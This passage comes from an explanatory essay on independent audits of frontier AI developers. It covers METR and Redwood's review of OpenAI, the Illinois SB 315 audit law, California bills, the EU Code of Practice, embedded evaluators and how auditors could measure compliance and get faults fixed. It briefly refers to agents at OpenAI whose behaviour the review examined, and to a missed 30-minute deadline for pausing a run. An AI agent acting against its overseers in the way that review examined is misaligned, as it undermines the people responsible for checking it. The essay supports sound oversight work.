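METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

METR also acknowledges, unusually for a reviewer, that it considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outside reviewers. This influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, although it stands by its findings. The pressure is understandable when a company can decline the next review. A legal duty to be audited would reduce that pressure, but a company that could choose its auditor might still prefer a lenient one.

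### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*).

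Each year, an independent auditor must determine whether the developer is following its own published safety framework. Akerman, a law firm, notes that California and New York also require such frameworks, but without a clear way to verify that companies comply with them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also identifies the audit as the notable difference from those states' laws.

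California nearly required audits before Illinois did. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding annual audits to the state's bill, but only from 2030, because the AI auditing industry was too young. The final law left them out. Auditors in Illinois will have to be ready by 2028, two years earlier than the committee thought realistic.

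The table compares the Illinois law with the two audits described above.

| | AstraZeneca, 2021 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Interviews and sample documents | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | The law sets rules on access |
| Independence | Outside firm, but the business picked the projects | Outside researchers, but OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Independent third party, retained by the developer |
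| Payment | By AstraZeneca | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Presumably by the developer |
| Publication | Findings for internal decision-makers | Public report, with OpenAI able to remove confidential material | The law sets rules on publication |
| Power to require a fix | Left to management | None, and repairs were out of scope | Depends on enforcement by the state |

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists rules on how long to keep records. An annual audit could come 11 months after an incident, when a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have little evidence of it left.

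### Other outside checks and how far they have got

California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence and transparency requirements, while SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Both bills had passed the legislature and were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI would prefer a federal system with common rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He adds that recent advances in AI led the company to back some California bills it had not previously supported.

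The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one, or if the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help more evaluators enter the field.

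An Illinois auditor will check whether a company did what it promised, while an evaluator under the EU code will examine what the model does. Neither would be enough alone, because OpenAI could keep every promise about a model that turned out to be dangerous, and a model could do well in an evaluator's tests even if the company had ignored its own safety procedures.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could in principle do both. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's researchers already have employee-level access at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the 27 June warning on the day, instead of arriving a month later with a list of excluded questions. But people who share an office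 for a year may become reluctant to embarrass one another, so rotating the evaluators and letting their own employer decide what they publish would be sensible.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee at each signatory company. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord could spread outside audits to developers that have never had one. However, it is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody could compel a company to fix a fault its auditor had found, or to hire a new auditor after dismissing a critical one.

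### What would the auditor measure against?

The main argument for outside audits is that developers have so far mostly reported on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift towards independent verification. Even the limited review at OpenAI produced fuller data and a better explanation of why the agents acted as they did. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that people also start following a rule when they know someone will ask about it.

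Critics of compulsory audits can fairly object that auditors have no settled standard to apply. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that every company shares, whereas an auditor in Illinois will apply a different framework to each developer. This could reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises to pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert and misses the deadline in two cases out of ten. Another promises only "appropriate action" and lets the run continue in all ten cases. An auditor might have to report that only the first company broke its promise.

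Some current promises are clear enough to check. For example, an auditor could report that on 20 September OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit for pausing a run, without needing a general theory of safe AI. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is much harder to check, and the auditor should name it in a list of promises that nobody could test. Developers would then have a reason to write more precise promises, because a long public list of untestable ones would look bad.

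Waiting for a complete standard could also mean that AI auditors spend years reading policies without examining the systems themselves. Financial auditing went through a similar delay. Raji and colleagues recount that auditors in the 1950s dealt with automated accounts by working "around the computer", and that companies built stronger controls into their accounting systems only in the 1970s, after a major fraud and a new law.

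But standardising the tests too early would be a mistake. A standard written in early 2026 from Anthropic's pre-release audits would have left out the kind of exercise that mattered most. It would be better to first standardise how auditors work, including what access they get, how they choose samples, how they check that the records are complete and what they must publish. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax audits in which a fixed, tested method was one of the best ways to make companies respect the results.

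Auditors also need a way to get faults repaired. For every serious finding, the hospital could name an owner, set a deadline and repeat the test that exposed the fault. If the agent had not passed the repeated test by the deadline, its approval would lapse, as it does after 90 days. The chief operating officer would then have to sign a new approval with the unresolved finding attached, so the auditor would not need the power to give orders.
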